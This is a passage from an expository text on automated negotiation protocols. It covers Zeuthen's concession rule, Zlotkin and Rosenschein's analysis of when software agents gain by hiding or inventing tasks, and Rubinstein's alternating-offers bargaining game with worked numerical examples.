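The loss is small here because the two deals are similar. In general, if each agent gets h from the better deal and l from the worse one, each holds out with probability (h − l)/(h + l). Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate the tie with two agents that each have a letter for the same address. One agent should take both letters, but it saves nothing, while the other saves the whole trip. Here l = 0, so both agents hold out with probability 1 and the talks always fail.

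Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the random strategy as the only equilibrium of the last step. In the division of 9 units there are two others, in which one agent always holds out and the other always concedes. These are efficient, but two identical programs have no way to determine which should concede. A coin toss visible to both before the last round would settle this. Neither agent would gain by ignoring the result, because the one chosen to concede would get 4 units by conceding and nothing by refusing, while the other would get 5 by holding out and an average of 4.5 by conceding. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss such arrangements, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced as correlated equilibria, but leave their use in negotiation protocols to future work.

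The problem also disappears if agents can propose lotteries. A and B could then both propose tossing a coin for the ninth unit. This deal has a Nash product of 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, compared with 20 for either fixed division. Zlotkin and Rosenschein find that Zeuthen's original strategy is in equilibrium when agents can propose such lotteries. The ten-unit example also has no tie, because a single deal has the largest product.

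### The one-step protocol

Rosenschein and Zlotkin also proposed a much simpler set of rules. Each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher Nash product becomes the agreement. If the products are equal, a coin toss decides. An agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the largest product and propose the one that gives it the highest utility.

With 9 units, A proposes 5 for itself and 4 for B, B proposes the reverse, and they toss a coin. Each gets 4.5 units on average, and the talks cannot fail. If A asked for 6 units instead, its proposal would have a product of 18 and lose to B's, which has a product of 20, so A would get 4 units for certain. The protocol is therefore stable, and it is efficient because the winning proposal always has the largest product available.

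The one-step protocol gives much the same result as gradual concession, without the rounds of offers or the risk at the end, but Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use it. Its rules build in the Nash solution, so it suits only agents whose designers already accept that solution as the right outcome. The monotonic concession protocol doesn't require this, because an agent can use it with any concession strategy.

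Endriss gives a different reason to keep studying gradual concession, which is that it directly formalises how people naturally negotiate. He does not present it as the best protocol, and he notes that it works badly when a seller's goods are perishable. The goods lose value to the seller as the talks go on, so a buyer may have good reason to lower its offer, which the protocol forbids.

### False reports

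Both protocols, played this way, require the agents to know each other's utility functions. An agent that follows Zeuthen's rule needs its opponent's utilities to calculate the opponent's ratio and work out how large a concession will make the opponent concede next. In the one-step protocol, the agents need both utility functions to compare the products.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider having both agents announce the missing information before they start and then negotiate as if it were true. This can give an agent a reason to lie.

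Endriss gives an example with two postal workers, Ann and Bob. Each has one letter for a near address and one for a far address, on different roads from the post office. If the addresses are 1 km and 2 km away, each worker would have to walk 6 km alone to deliver both letters and return. They can exchange letters before they leave, and a worker's utility is the distance saved.

If both workers tell the truth, the best deal is for one to take both near letters and the other to take both far letters. The worker with the near letters walks 2 km and saves 4 km, and the other walks 4 km and saves 2 km. A coin toss decides who takes which letters, so each saves 3 km on average.

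Bob can do better by hiding his letter for the near address. He then appears to need to walk only 4 km, so going to the far address would apparently save him nothing. Under the deal with the largest Nash product, Ann now goes to the far address and Bob goes to the near one, where he also delivers the hidden letter. Bob saves 4 km for certain and Ann saves 2 km.

Bob could also invent a letter for a house 3 km beyond the near address, so that he appears to need a 12 km walk. Ann would not agree to go to that house, since the trip would take her 8 km and she could deliver all her own letters in 6. The deal with the largest product again sends Ann to the far address, while Bob takes the other road. He delivers the near letters and turns back after 1 km, so he saves 4 km, and Ann cannot check whether he went any further. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such an invented task a phantom task.

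Bob's gain in both cases comes entirely from Ann, and together they still save 6 km. If both hide their near letters, however, they save less. They toss a coin to decide who takes the far letters, and each then has to deliver a near letter as well. The loser saves nothing and the winner saves 4 km, so each saves 2 km on average.

A decoy task is also fictitious, but the liar can produce it if necessary. Bob could write a letter to the distant house and hand it over if Ann had to deliver it. Decoys are harder to deter than phantoms because demanding to see the letter does not expose the lie.

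### Which lies pay

Whether a lie pays depends on the kind of problem the agents face. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish three kinds of domain:

- In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of tasks that it could complete alone without interference. The agents negotiate only to save work by exchanging tasks, as Ann and Bob do.
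- In a state-oriented domain, each agent wants to bring the world into one of a set of acceptable states. Its actions can have side effects that help or hinder the other agent, so the agents' goals may conflict.
- In a worth-oriented domain, each agent assigns a value to every possible state. An agent can therefore settle for a state that only partly achieves its goal.

Every task-oriented domain is a special case of a state-oriented one, and every state-oriented domain is a special case of a worth-oriented one.

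Zlotkin and Rosenschein's most detailed results on lying concern task-oriented domains, which they classify by how the costs of tasks combine. Let c(X) be the cost to one agent of completing a set of tasks X.

A domain is subadditive if c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y), so that combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately. Delivering letters is subadditive if the agents have to return to the post office, but may not be if they can stop after the last delivery. For example, if two addresses are 1 km from the post office in opposite directions, separate one-way trips total 2 km, while a single trip to both is 3 km.

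A domain is concave if adding new tasks to a large set never adds more work than adding them to a smaller set within it. Answering database queries is a concave domain, because the results of other queries can only reduce the work a new one takes. Letter delivery is concave if the roads branch without forming loops, but it is not concave on every map.

A domain is modular if c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y), so combining two sets of tasks saves only the cost of the tasks they share. The fax-sending domain is modular, since the only cost is connecting to each destination and one connection can carry any number of faxes. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

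The kind of deal also matters. A pure deal assigns each task to a particular agent. A mixed deal divides the tasks into two parts and assigns them by lottery. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one agent does all the tasks.

The table shows which lies can benefit an agent when two agents reach the deal with the largest Nash product. "Penalty" means the opponent has some chance of discovering the lie, so a severe enough penalty removes the incentive to lie.

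| Domain | Kind of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Penalty | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Penalty | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
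| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

Only all-or-nothing deals in concave domains, including modular ones, rule out every lie. In Ann and Bob's case, for example, the lottery deal with the largest product divides the apparent saving equally. If their declared distances are a and b km, and one agent could do everything in c km, each appears to save (a + b − c)/2 km. When both tell the truth, this is (6 + 6 − 6)/2 = 3 km.

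If Bob hides his near letter, his declared walk falls to 4 km and each appears to save 2 km. For this split, Bob takes all the letters with probability 1/3. Otherwise, he walks only the 2 km needed to deliver the hidden letter. His true expected walk is 3⅓ km, so he saves 2⅔ km, less than the 3 km he would save by telling the truth.

Bob does worse with the phantom letter. His declared cost is now 12 km, and he has to take all the letters with probability 3/4. When he does, he actually walks 6 km, so he saves only 1.5 km on average. In the remaining quarter of cases, Ann has to deliver everything and will ask for a letter that does not exist.

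With other mixed deals, an agent can again gain by hiding tasks. If Bob hides his near letter, a deal that sends him to the near address and Ann to the far one appears to save them 2 km each, as the all-or-nothing lottery does. The agents therefore have no reason to prefer the lottery, and under this deal Bob really saves 4 km.

An agent cannot gain by declaring decoy tasks in a concave domain when the agents use lotteries. Decoys increase the liar's declared cost a by at least as much as they increase the joint cost c, so the honest agent's share of the saving, (a + b − c)/2, stays the same or rises. Since a lie cannot increase the total saving, the liar's share cannot rise.

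This protection fails on some maps with loops. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, an agent can deliver its own letters in a round trip of 6, and its opponent can deliver its own in 4. One agent could deliver everything in 7, so each saves 1.5 if both are honest. The first agent then adds a decoy letter for an address that it could pass on its own round trip without lengthening it. Its declared trip is still 6, but the trip needed to deliver everything rises to 9. Each agent now appears to save 0.5, but the liar actually saves 1.72 because it skips the decoy when it has to deliver everything. Its opponent really does save only 0.5.

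The liar does not need to know its opponent's tasks in detail. In an all-or-nothing deal, it does all the tasks with probability ½ + (a − b)/(2c), where a is its own cost, b is its opponent's cost and c is the cost of doing all the tasks. If a is higher than b, any decoy that increases c without changing a reduces this probability. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that an agent that knows only that its costs are higher than its opponent's can invent decoys that may help it and will never hurt it.

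Zlotkin and Rosenschein also point out that all-or-nothing deals may take longer to carry out than deals that divide the letters. Comparing deals only by distance saved ignores this difference. If both agents had to wait at the post office until the last letter arrived, they might prefer a deal with more walking that takes less time.

### Lies about goals and their worth

Lying is harder to prevent in state-oriented domains, because an agent may achieve its opponent's hidden goal by accident. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, A wants a black block on top of a grey one in a particular slot, and B wants a white block on top of a grey one in another slot. Alone, each agent would need 8 operations, each of which picks up or puts down a block. Together they can achieve both goals in 8 operations, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. If they draw lots for the two roles, each saves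 4 operations on average.

A can pretend that its goal is only to have the black block on top of any block in its slot. A could achieve this alone in 2 operations, so it appears unwilling to do more than 2, and B has to do the other 6. The only arrangement that satisfies both B's goal and A's pretended goal is the one A actually wants, so A saves 6 operations and B saves 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a protocol for state-oriented domains that makes honesty each agent's best strategy when goals are private.

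Agents sometimes know each other's goals but not what those goals are worth. Two robots that meet at a narrow bridge, for example, each know that the other wants to cross, but not how much effort crossing is worth to it. A goal's worth is the most effort an agent would make to achieve it, much like a buyer's reservation value. If the agents declare their worths and then divide the apparent surplus equally, each can reduce its share of the work by declaring a low worth, but they reach no deal if both declare too low.

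Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant protocol for handling low declarations of worth. If both agents declare a worth below what it would cost them to act alone, the strict protocol ends the talks, while the tolerant one lets them continue. If only one agent does so, both protocols let the other make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or act alone.

Suppose acting alone would cost each agent 10, while a joint plan has one role that costs 4 and another that costs 8. If each agent's goal is worth 15, both can declare a worth of 10 and draw lots for the roles. Neither has a reason to declare less, because that would let the other make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is stable and efficient even though both agents are lying about what their goals are worth.

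The protocols differ if each goal is worth only 8. Neither agent would act alone, but both would gain from the joint plan, which costs each of them 6 on average. Under the strict protocol, the talks end as soon as both declare 8. The tolerant protocol allows the deal, but an agent that expects its opponent to declare 8 can declare 4 and take the lower-cost role for certain. If both try this, there is no deal, because their declared worths total 8 and the plan costs 12.

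Of the nine situations Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyze, this is the only one in which the two protocols perform differently. The strict protocol is stable but inefficient, and the tolerant one is efficient but unstable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that an agent may not know enough about its opponent to be sure of gaining from the tolerant protocol. Economists have proved in general terms that private valuations create a similar obstacle to efficient trade between buyers and sellers.

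### More than two parties

Some deals require three or more agents. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle, each holding the item it likes second best. Each agent most wants the item held by the neighbour on its left and least wants the item held by the neighbour on its right. Any swap between two agents would leave one with its least favourite item, so no pair can agree. If all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favourite.

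Endriss extends the monotonic concession protocol to such groups. The talks end in agreement when one agent makes a proposal that every other agent likes at least as much as its own. For each of his seven definitions of a concession, the table shows whether the talks are guaranteed to end, whether at least one agent can always concede until there is an agreement, and whether the other agents can detect a false concession.

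| Concession | What the new proposal must do | Talks always end? | Concession always possible? | Others can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Be better for every other agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | Be better for at least one other agent | No | Yes | If they share information |
| Pareto | Be better for at least one other agent and worse for none | Yes | No | If they share information |
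| Utilitarian | Increase the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Increase the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Increase the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every deal has positive utility for all | No |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the agent that makes it | Yes | Yes | No |

No definition has all three properties. Weak concessions are the only ones that may go on forever.

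Pareto concessions can leave the agents stuck. Suppose there are only three deals, which give agents 1, 2 and 3 utilities of (2, 3, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2). Agent 1 has proposed the first deal, agent 2 the second and agent 3 the third. Each proposal is unacceptable to one of the other agents. But if any agent changes its proposal, the new one will be worse for one of the others, so no agent can make a Pareto concession. Endriss considers this a more serious fault than endless talks, which designers can stop by tightening the definition of a concession. The only way to free stuck agents is to loosen that definition.

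Zeuthen's rule is also difficult to extend to more than two agents. One option is for each agent to calculate its ratio using whichever of the other proposals is worst for it, and for the agent with the lowest ratio to concede. In one of Endriss's examples, three agents have proposed deals with utilities of (10, 9, 9), (8, 10, 5) and (8, 5, 10). Agent 1 has a ratio of 0.2 and the others have ratios of 0.5, so agent 1 should concede. However, nothing it can offer would raise its own ratio or change the others', so the negotiation gets stuck. Agent 1 is also chosen to concede even though its proposal has the highest Nash product, 810 compared with 400 for each of the others. This can't happen with two agents, because the one with the lower ratio always has the proposal with the lower product.

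Another option is to ignore the ratios and have the agent whose proposal has the lowest product of utilities concede. This can lead to a deal that doesn't have the highest product. If the three agents' proposals have utilities of (5, 3, 3), (4, 2, 10) and (4, 10, 2), every agent likes the first at least as much as its own, so the talks end there, even though its product is 45 and the other two have products of 80. Endriss is unsure whether this could happen in practice, because agents 2 and 3 would have had to open with proposals that were not their favourites.

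According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), the most widely adopted protocol for negotiations among several agents is the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which an agent may either accept the most recent offer or make a new one. Gradual concession still has specialised uses. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) applies it to regrouping the modules of a computer program. The agents move one module at a time and choose the available concession that gives up the least, a principle the paper takes from Zeuthen. On a system with 113 modules, each step took an average of 1.24 seconds on a desktop computer.

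## Rubinstein's alternating-offers game and its single equilibrium

Under Zeuthen's rule, agents concede because holding out might end the talks, whereas in Rubinstein's game they can bargain forever but settle because they lose by waiting. Binmore and colleagues cite the economist John Cross, who wrote in 1969 that if parties did not care when they agreed, they would not care whether they agreed at all.

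### The rules

Two agents have a surplus of size 1, which they can divide as finely as they like. They bargain as follows:

1. Agent 1 proposes a division.
2. Agent 2 accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, the agents carry out the division and the game ends.
3. If agent 2 rejects the proposal, one round passes and agent 2 makes a counter-offer, which agent 1 accepts or rejects.
4. The agents continue to take turns until one of them accepts.

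The rules set no limit on the number of rounds, and a rejected offer does not restrict later offers. An agent that has just offered 40 percent of the surplus may offer 30 percent next time, which the monotonic concession protocol forbids.

Each agent has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. A share x received after t rejections is therefore worth δᵗ × x. With a discount factor of 0.9, half of the surplus after two rejections is worth 0.81 × 0.5, or 0.405. If the agents never agree, both get zero. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, also assume that an agent cares only about its share and when it receives it, so it does not mind accepting less than it turned down earlier.

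Unlike Ståhl's games, Rubinstein's has no last round from which to reason backwards. But whenever agent 1 is about to propose, the rest of the game has the same structure as the whole game.

### Why any split can be a Nash equilibrium

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, describes a pair of strategies that supports any chosen split. Each agent always proposes that split and rejects any offer that gives it less than its share.

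The two programs negotiating over the block of computing time have a surplus of $60 to divide. If both aim for $30 each, neither can gain by deviating alone, because asking for more only causes a delay and asking for less gives money away. The same would be true if both aimed for $59 for the buyer and $1 for the seller.

But these strategies contain an empty threat. Suppose both programs have a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer asks for $32, leaving the seller $28. The seller's strategy is to refuse and collect $30 in the next round. But $30 one round later is worth only $27 now, so the seller does better by accepting $28. The buyer can work this out, so it has no reason to settle for $30. The same argument applies to any split that both agents would propose, because whichever agent responds loses something by waiting for its share.

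### Deriving the split

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's threat to refuse has to be credible. The proposer therefore leaves the other agent exactly what waiting would be worth to it. Let x be agent 1's share when agent 1 proposes, and y its share when agent 2 proposes. Two conditions follow:

- Agent 2 is indifferent between accepting agent 1's offer and waiting to make its own: 1 − x = δ₂ × (1 − y)
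- Agent 1 is indifferent between accepting agent 2's offer and waiting to make its own: y = δ₁ × x

Replacing y in the first condition with δ₁x gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, and solving for x gives:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the buyer proposes first, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller, the buyer gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714 of the surplus. That is $42.86 of the $60, so the price is $57.14 and the seller gains $17.14. If the seller refused, it could propose a price of $61.43 in the next round and gain $21.43. Discounted by 0.8, that later gain is worth $17.14 now, so the seller cannot gain by refusing.

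If both programs have a discount factor of 0.9, the buyer's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. The buyer gains $31.58 and the seller $28.42. The programs are equally patient, so the buyer gains more only because it made the first offer.

### The strategies and immediate agreement

The equilibrium strategies are:

- Agent 1 always proposes to keep x, and accepts any proposal that gives it at least y.
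- Agent 2 always proposes to keep 1 − y, and accepts any proposal that gives it at least 1 − x.

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, agent 1 always asks for 0.714 and accepts 0.643 or more. Agent 2 always asks for 0.357 and accepts 0.286 or more. Neither strategy depends on earlier offers. Even if agent 2 has refused a good offer ten times in a row, agent 1 makes the same offer on its next turn.

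To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose it is agent 1's turn to propose. Asking for less than 0.714 gives it less. If it asks for more, agent 2 refuses and offers it 0.643 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.643, or 0.579, now. When agent 1 responds to an offer, it can always refuse and get 0.714 a round later, which is worth 0.643 now, so it should accept anything above 0.643 and refuse anything below. The same check works for agent 2.

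An agent offered exactly its minimum is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but in equilibrium it must accept. If agent 2 refused an offer of exactly 0.286, agent 1 would want to offer slightly more. Agent 2 would accept any such offer, but agent 1 could always do better with a smaller increase, so it would have no best offer.

The agents settle in the first round because delay destroys value that the proposer could keep. If agent 2 refused the opening offer, the deal in the next round would be worth 0.579 to agent 1 and 0.286 to agent 2, valued from the first round, for a total of 0.864. An agreement now is worth 1, so agent 1 can give agent 2 its 0.286 and keep the extra 0.136 on top of its own 0.579. The split therefore depends on later rounds that the agents never play.

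### Why there is no other equilibrium

The two indifference conditions identify one equilibrium, but they don't rule out others in which the agents use more complicated strategies or settle late. Rubinstein proved that there are no others, but Rasmusen (2001) notes that the proof is difficult because it covers many kinds of bargaining cost at once. Most economists now use a shorter proof from *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984), a paper about a firm that can switch between its workers and unemployed outsiders.

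A simpler game from Osborne and Rubinstein introduces the method. Suppose only agent 1 ever makes offers, and let M be the most that agent 2 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. If agent 2 refuses an offer, it faces the same game again and gets at most M one round later, which is worth δ₂M now. It therefore accepts any offer above δ₂M, and agent 1 never needs to offer more than that. M therefore cannot exceed δ₂M, so M must be zero. Agent 1 takes everything even if agent 2 is almost perfectly patient, because agent 2 lacks the right to make counter-offers that gives it power in Rubinstein's game.

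With alternating offers, the proof requires both the highest and lowest payoffs that each agent can get across all subgame-perfect equilibria when it proposes first. Let M₁ and m₁ be these payoffs for agent 1, and M₂ and m₂ for agent 2.

Start with agent 2's worst payoff. When agent 2 proposes, agent 1 can refuse and become the proposer, but it then gets at most M₁ one round later. It therefore accepts any offer worth more than δ₁M₁, so agent 2 can be sure of getting nearly all of the rest:

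m₂ ≥ 1 − δ₁M₁

Now take agent 1's best payoff. When agent 1 proposes, agent 2 can refuse and get at least m₂ one round later, so it rejects any offer below δ₂m₂. Agent 1 therefore cannot keep more than the rest:

M₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂m₂

Agent 1 might also make an offer that it expects agent 2 to refuse, a case Ray includes in his version of the proof. This does not help agent 1, because agent 2 would get at least m₂ in the next round, so agent 1 would get at most 1 − m₂ and would get it later.

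Combining the two inequalities gives M₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M₁), and so:

M₁ ≤ (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The same reasoning, starting from agent 2's best payoff, gives m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂M₂ and M₂ ≤ 1 − δ₁m₁. Together these give:

m₁ ≥ (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The worst payoff cannot be higher than the best, so both equal x. Agent 2 can secure the remaining 1 − x by refusing and making its own offer. The two payoffs add up to the whole surplus, so agreement cannot be delayed. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, therefore, agent 1 proposes x and agent 2 accepts at once.

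Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, reaches the same point by narrowing the range of possible payoffs step by step. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, agent 2 can never get more than the whole surplus, so agent 1 can secure at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it proposes. Agent 1 therefore refuses anything below 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so agent 2 can get at most 0.82 when it proposes. Agent 1 can then secure 1 − 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.344, and so on. A similar argument lowers the most that agent 1 can get.

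| Times repeated | Least agent 1 can get | Most agent 1 can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.448 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 0.725 |
| 20 | 0.713 | 0.715 |

Each repetition multiplies the gap by δ₁δ₂, which is 0.72 here. The gap narrows more slowly when the agents are more patient. If both discount factors are 0.99, it shrinks by only about 2 percent each time, so the agents must reason much further ahead to reach the same precision.

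### Rubinstein's assumptions about time

Discount factors are a special case. Rubinstein's theorem requires only that each agent's preferences over shares and dates have certain properties, which Binmore and colleagues list:

- At any given date, an agent prefers a larger share to a smaller one.
- An agent prefers to receive a positive share sooner, and prefers a late agreement on such a share to none at all.
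- The comparison between one share now and another share a round later is the same at every date.
- Preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in a share or date do not suddenly reverse a strict preference.
- Any share in the next round, however small, is equivalent to some share now.
- The larger an agent's share, the more compensation it needs for waiting a round.

Preferences with the first five properties can be represented by a payoff of φ(a) × δᵗ for a share a received after t rejections, where φ rises with the share. The sixth property ensures that the two indifference conditions have a single solution. The solution is also unique whenever φ is concave for both agents, as it is for the agent in the ten-unit example whose utility is the square root of its units.

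The third property makes every game that starts with agent 1's proposal the same. It would not hold for a seller of concert tickets, because waiting a day loses little of the tickets' value a month before the concert but all of it on the last evening. Such a known deadline changes the game, since the agents can again reason backwards from the end.

### Patience, the first offer and short rounds

The table gives agent 1's share for several pairs of discount factors.

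| δ₁ | δ₂ | Agent 1's share if it proposes first | Agent 1's share if agent 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.962 | 0.952 |

An agent's share rises with its own patience and falls with its opponent's. As one agent's discount factor approaches 1 and the other's stays fixed, the patient agent's share approaches the whole surplus. If agent 2's discount factor is zero, it gets nothing from waiting, so agent 1 takes everything, as in the single-offer game. Binmore and colleagues add that greater patience never hurts an agent in the general version of the model either.

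Proposing first is an advantage because a responder who refuses must wait a round, which reduces the value of any later agreement. If both agents have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). The advantage is large when δ is small and almost disappears when δ is close to 1.

Shorter rounds bring both discount factors closer to 1 without changing how impatient one agent is compared with the other. Suppose that each agent discounts later payoffs at a continuous rate r and a round lasts for a time Δ, so that its discount factor is e^(−rΔ). When Δ is very small, 1 − e^(−rΔ) is approximately rΔ. The numerator of the formula is then about r₂Δ and the denominator about (r₁ + r₂)Δ. As Vartiainen derives, agent 1's share therefore approaches:

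r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 are for one-day rounds, the discount rates are about 0.105 and 0.223 a day, and agent 1's share approaches 0.679 as rounds get shorter. With daily rounds, agent 1 gets 0.714 if it proposes first and 0.643 if it doesn't. With hourly rounds, it gets 0.681 or 0.678, so the order of moves hardly matters. The seller still gets over a third less than it would from an equal split, because it is more impatient.

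Binmore and colleagues give another reason to concentrate on short rounds. The rules require an agent that has just rejected an offer to wait a whole round before making a counteroffer, although it would rather do so at once. Shorter rounds make the result depend less on this artificial timetable. The limit of very short rounds seems to suit programs especially well, since they can exchange offers in milliseconds, but it causes a different problem when offers are in whole cents.

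### Fixed costs per round

Some costs of bargaining, such as the fee for an online service or a negotiator's wages, do not depend on how much an agent stands to gain. Rubinstein also solved the game in which agent 1 pays a fixed cost c₁ for each round of delay, agent 2 pays c₂, and neither discounts the future. Agent 1 takes the whole surplus if c₁ is lower than c₂ and gets only c₂ if c₁ is higher.

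The indifference conditions explain why the results are so extreme. Agent 2 is indifferent to waiting if x − y = c₂, and agent 1 is indifferent if x − y = c₁. Both conditions can hold only if the costs are equal. If the costs differ, one agent's share must be zero when the other proposes.

If agent 1 has the lower cost, it can demand everything and agent 2 will accept. If agent 2 refused, it could keep at most c₁ in the next round, because agent 1 would rather wait than accept less than 1 − c₁. But reaching that round would cost agent 2 c₂, which is more than c₁. If agent 2 has the lower cost, it can take everything in its own turn, so agent 1, proposing first, must leave it 1 − c₂ and keeps c₂.

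A two-cent change in the seller's cost of delay can shift almost the entire surplus. Suppose the buyer's program proposes first and pays $1.00 for each round of delay. If the seller pays $1.01 per round, the price is $40 and the buyer gets the whole $60 surplus. If the seller pays $0.99, the price is $99.01 and the buyer gets 99 cents.

Discounting prevents this because the cost of waiting is proportional to an agent's share. An agent with a small share loses little by waiting, so it can credibly refuse even less. With fixed costs, an agent that expects only $2 loses as much by waiting as one that expects $58, so having a small share doesn't make it easier to refuse.

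When the costs are equal, the two conditions become the same and have many solutions. Any split that gives agent 1 at least the common cost c is then an equilibrium outcome. Osborne and Rubinstein leave the proof as an exercise. If c is no more than a third of the surplus, some equilibria also involve delay.

Rational agents can waste a round on purpose. Suppose, for example, that a buyer and a seller are dividing $60 and each extra round costs each program $5. The buyer opens by demanding the whole $60. The seller refuses and proposes $30 each, which the buyer accepts, so each ends up with $25. Both would do better if the buyer proposed an equal split immediately, but both programs treat any opening other than a demand for the full $60 as a sign that the buyer will give in. After such an opening, the seller expects to get the whole $60 in the next round, so it refuses anything below $55.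 Opening differently would therefore get the buyer at most $5, compared with $25 from wasting a round.

Similar expectations support the seller's proposal. If it proposes anything other than $30 each, both programs expect the buyer to get everything in the next round, so the buyer refuses less than $55 and the seller gets at most $5. The buyer must get at least 2c from the delayed deal to make its $5 alternative unattractive, and the seller must get at least c. The surplus must therefore be at least 3c, which gives the limit of one third.

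Binmore and colleagues point out that such delays do not necessarily disappear when the time between offers becomes negligible. This is a reason for designers to be careful with flat fees. A designer might charge two programs the same fee for every rejected offer to speed up their talks. In theory, if that fee is their only cost of delay, it leaves the split undetermined and allows deliberate delay. Unequal fees would give nearly everything to whichever program pays less.

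### Offers in whole cents

Rubinstein's theorem also assumes that agents can make arbitrarily small changes to their offers. Binmore and colleagues consider two agents who divide a dollar into whole cents. If the agents share a discount factor above 0.99, every division is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Each agent always proposes the same split, such as 50 cents each, and refuses less than its share. With a discount factor of 0.995, 50 cents in the next round are worth 49.75 cents now. These strategies failed when the surplus was perfectly divisible because agent 1 could offer 49.9 cents, which agent 2 would have to accept. When offers must be in whole cents, the next offer below 50 cents is 49, and agent 2 prefers to wait. Its threat to refuse is credible because agent 1 cannot ask for less than one extra cent.

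The same calculation works for any number of equal units. An agent that expects s units will refuse s − 1 if s − 1 is less than δs. When there are n units in total and both agents value each unit equally, every division is therefore an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is above 1 − 1/n. This limit is 0.99 for a dollar divided into cents, 0.9 for ten units and 0.5 for two. Osborne and Rubinstein use two indivisible items to show that above 0.5 the agents may also settle after any number of rounds. Below 0.5, each would get one item at once, because the responder would rather have one item now than both later.

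Even a small unit of money may not be negligible when rounds are short, because the cost of delay is then small too. In *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) considered risk-neutral agents who divide a sum in whole cents and whose only cost of delay is interest at 10 percent a year. They calculated that any efficient division of a sum up to the amount in the table is an equilibrium outcome.

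| Length of a round | Largest sum |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $36.50 |
| 1 hour | $876 |
| 1 minute | $52,576 |
| 1 second | $3,225,806 |

For the $60 surplus, hourly rounds are already short enough to make every whole-cent price from $40 to $100 an equilibrium. With daily rounds, the simple strategies still support any price that gives neither side more than $36.50, which means roughly $63.50 to $76.50. With one-millisecond rounds, the largest sum in the table would be more than $3 billion.

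The agents can also take a long time to settle. Van Damme and colleagues prove that, when rounds are this short, any division can be the outcome in any round. The agents follow a planned series of rejections, and if one of them departs from it, both switch to an equilibrium in which that agent gets nothing. Van Damme and colleagues rule out only perpetual disagreement and an agreement that gives both agents nothing. Risk aversion narrows the range of equilibria, because a risk-averse agent loses a smaller proportion of its utility when it gives up a unit, which makes waiting harder to justify.

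Economists disagree about how useful this result is. van Damme and colleagues call Rubinstein's model an "imbalanced idealization" because it depends on the tiny amounts of interest lost through delay but ignores the equally tiny effect of the smallest coin. They doubt that either would influence real bargainers. Binmore and colleagues think the choice of model depends on whether the agents measure time or money more finely. They judge that money is usually measured more finely, and that Rubinstein's result is still useful in that case.

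Programs can often divide time much more finely than the things they bargain over. A program may send thousands of offers a second but have to state its price in whole cents. Other deals may be coarser still, because they involve whole processors, delivery slots or letters to exchange. If interest is the only cost of delay, waiting one second for $30 costs about a ten-millionth of a dollar, far less than a cent. Rubinstein's formula then gives a precise split, but a program that insists on a completely different one may be just as rational.

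This matters when different companies write the two programs. Suppose the buyer's program follows an equilibrium with a price of $60 and the seller's follows one with a price of $80. Each strategy is a best reply to an opponent that expects the same price, but together the two programs reject each other's offers forever. Both designers calculated an equilibrium correctly, but they chose different ones, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

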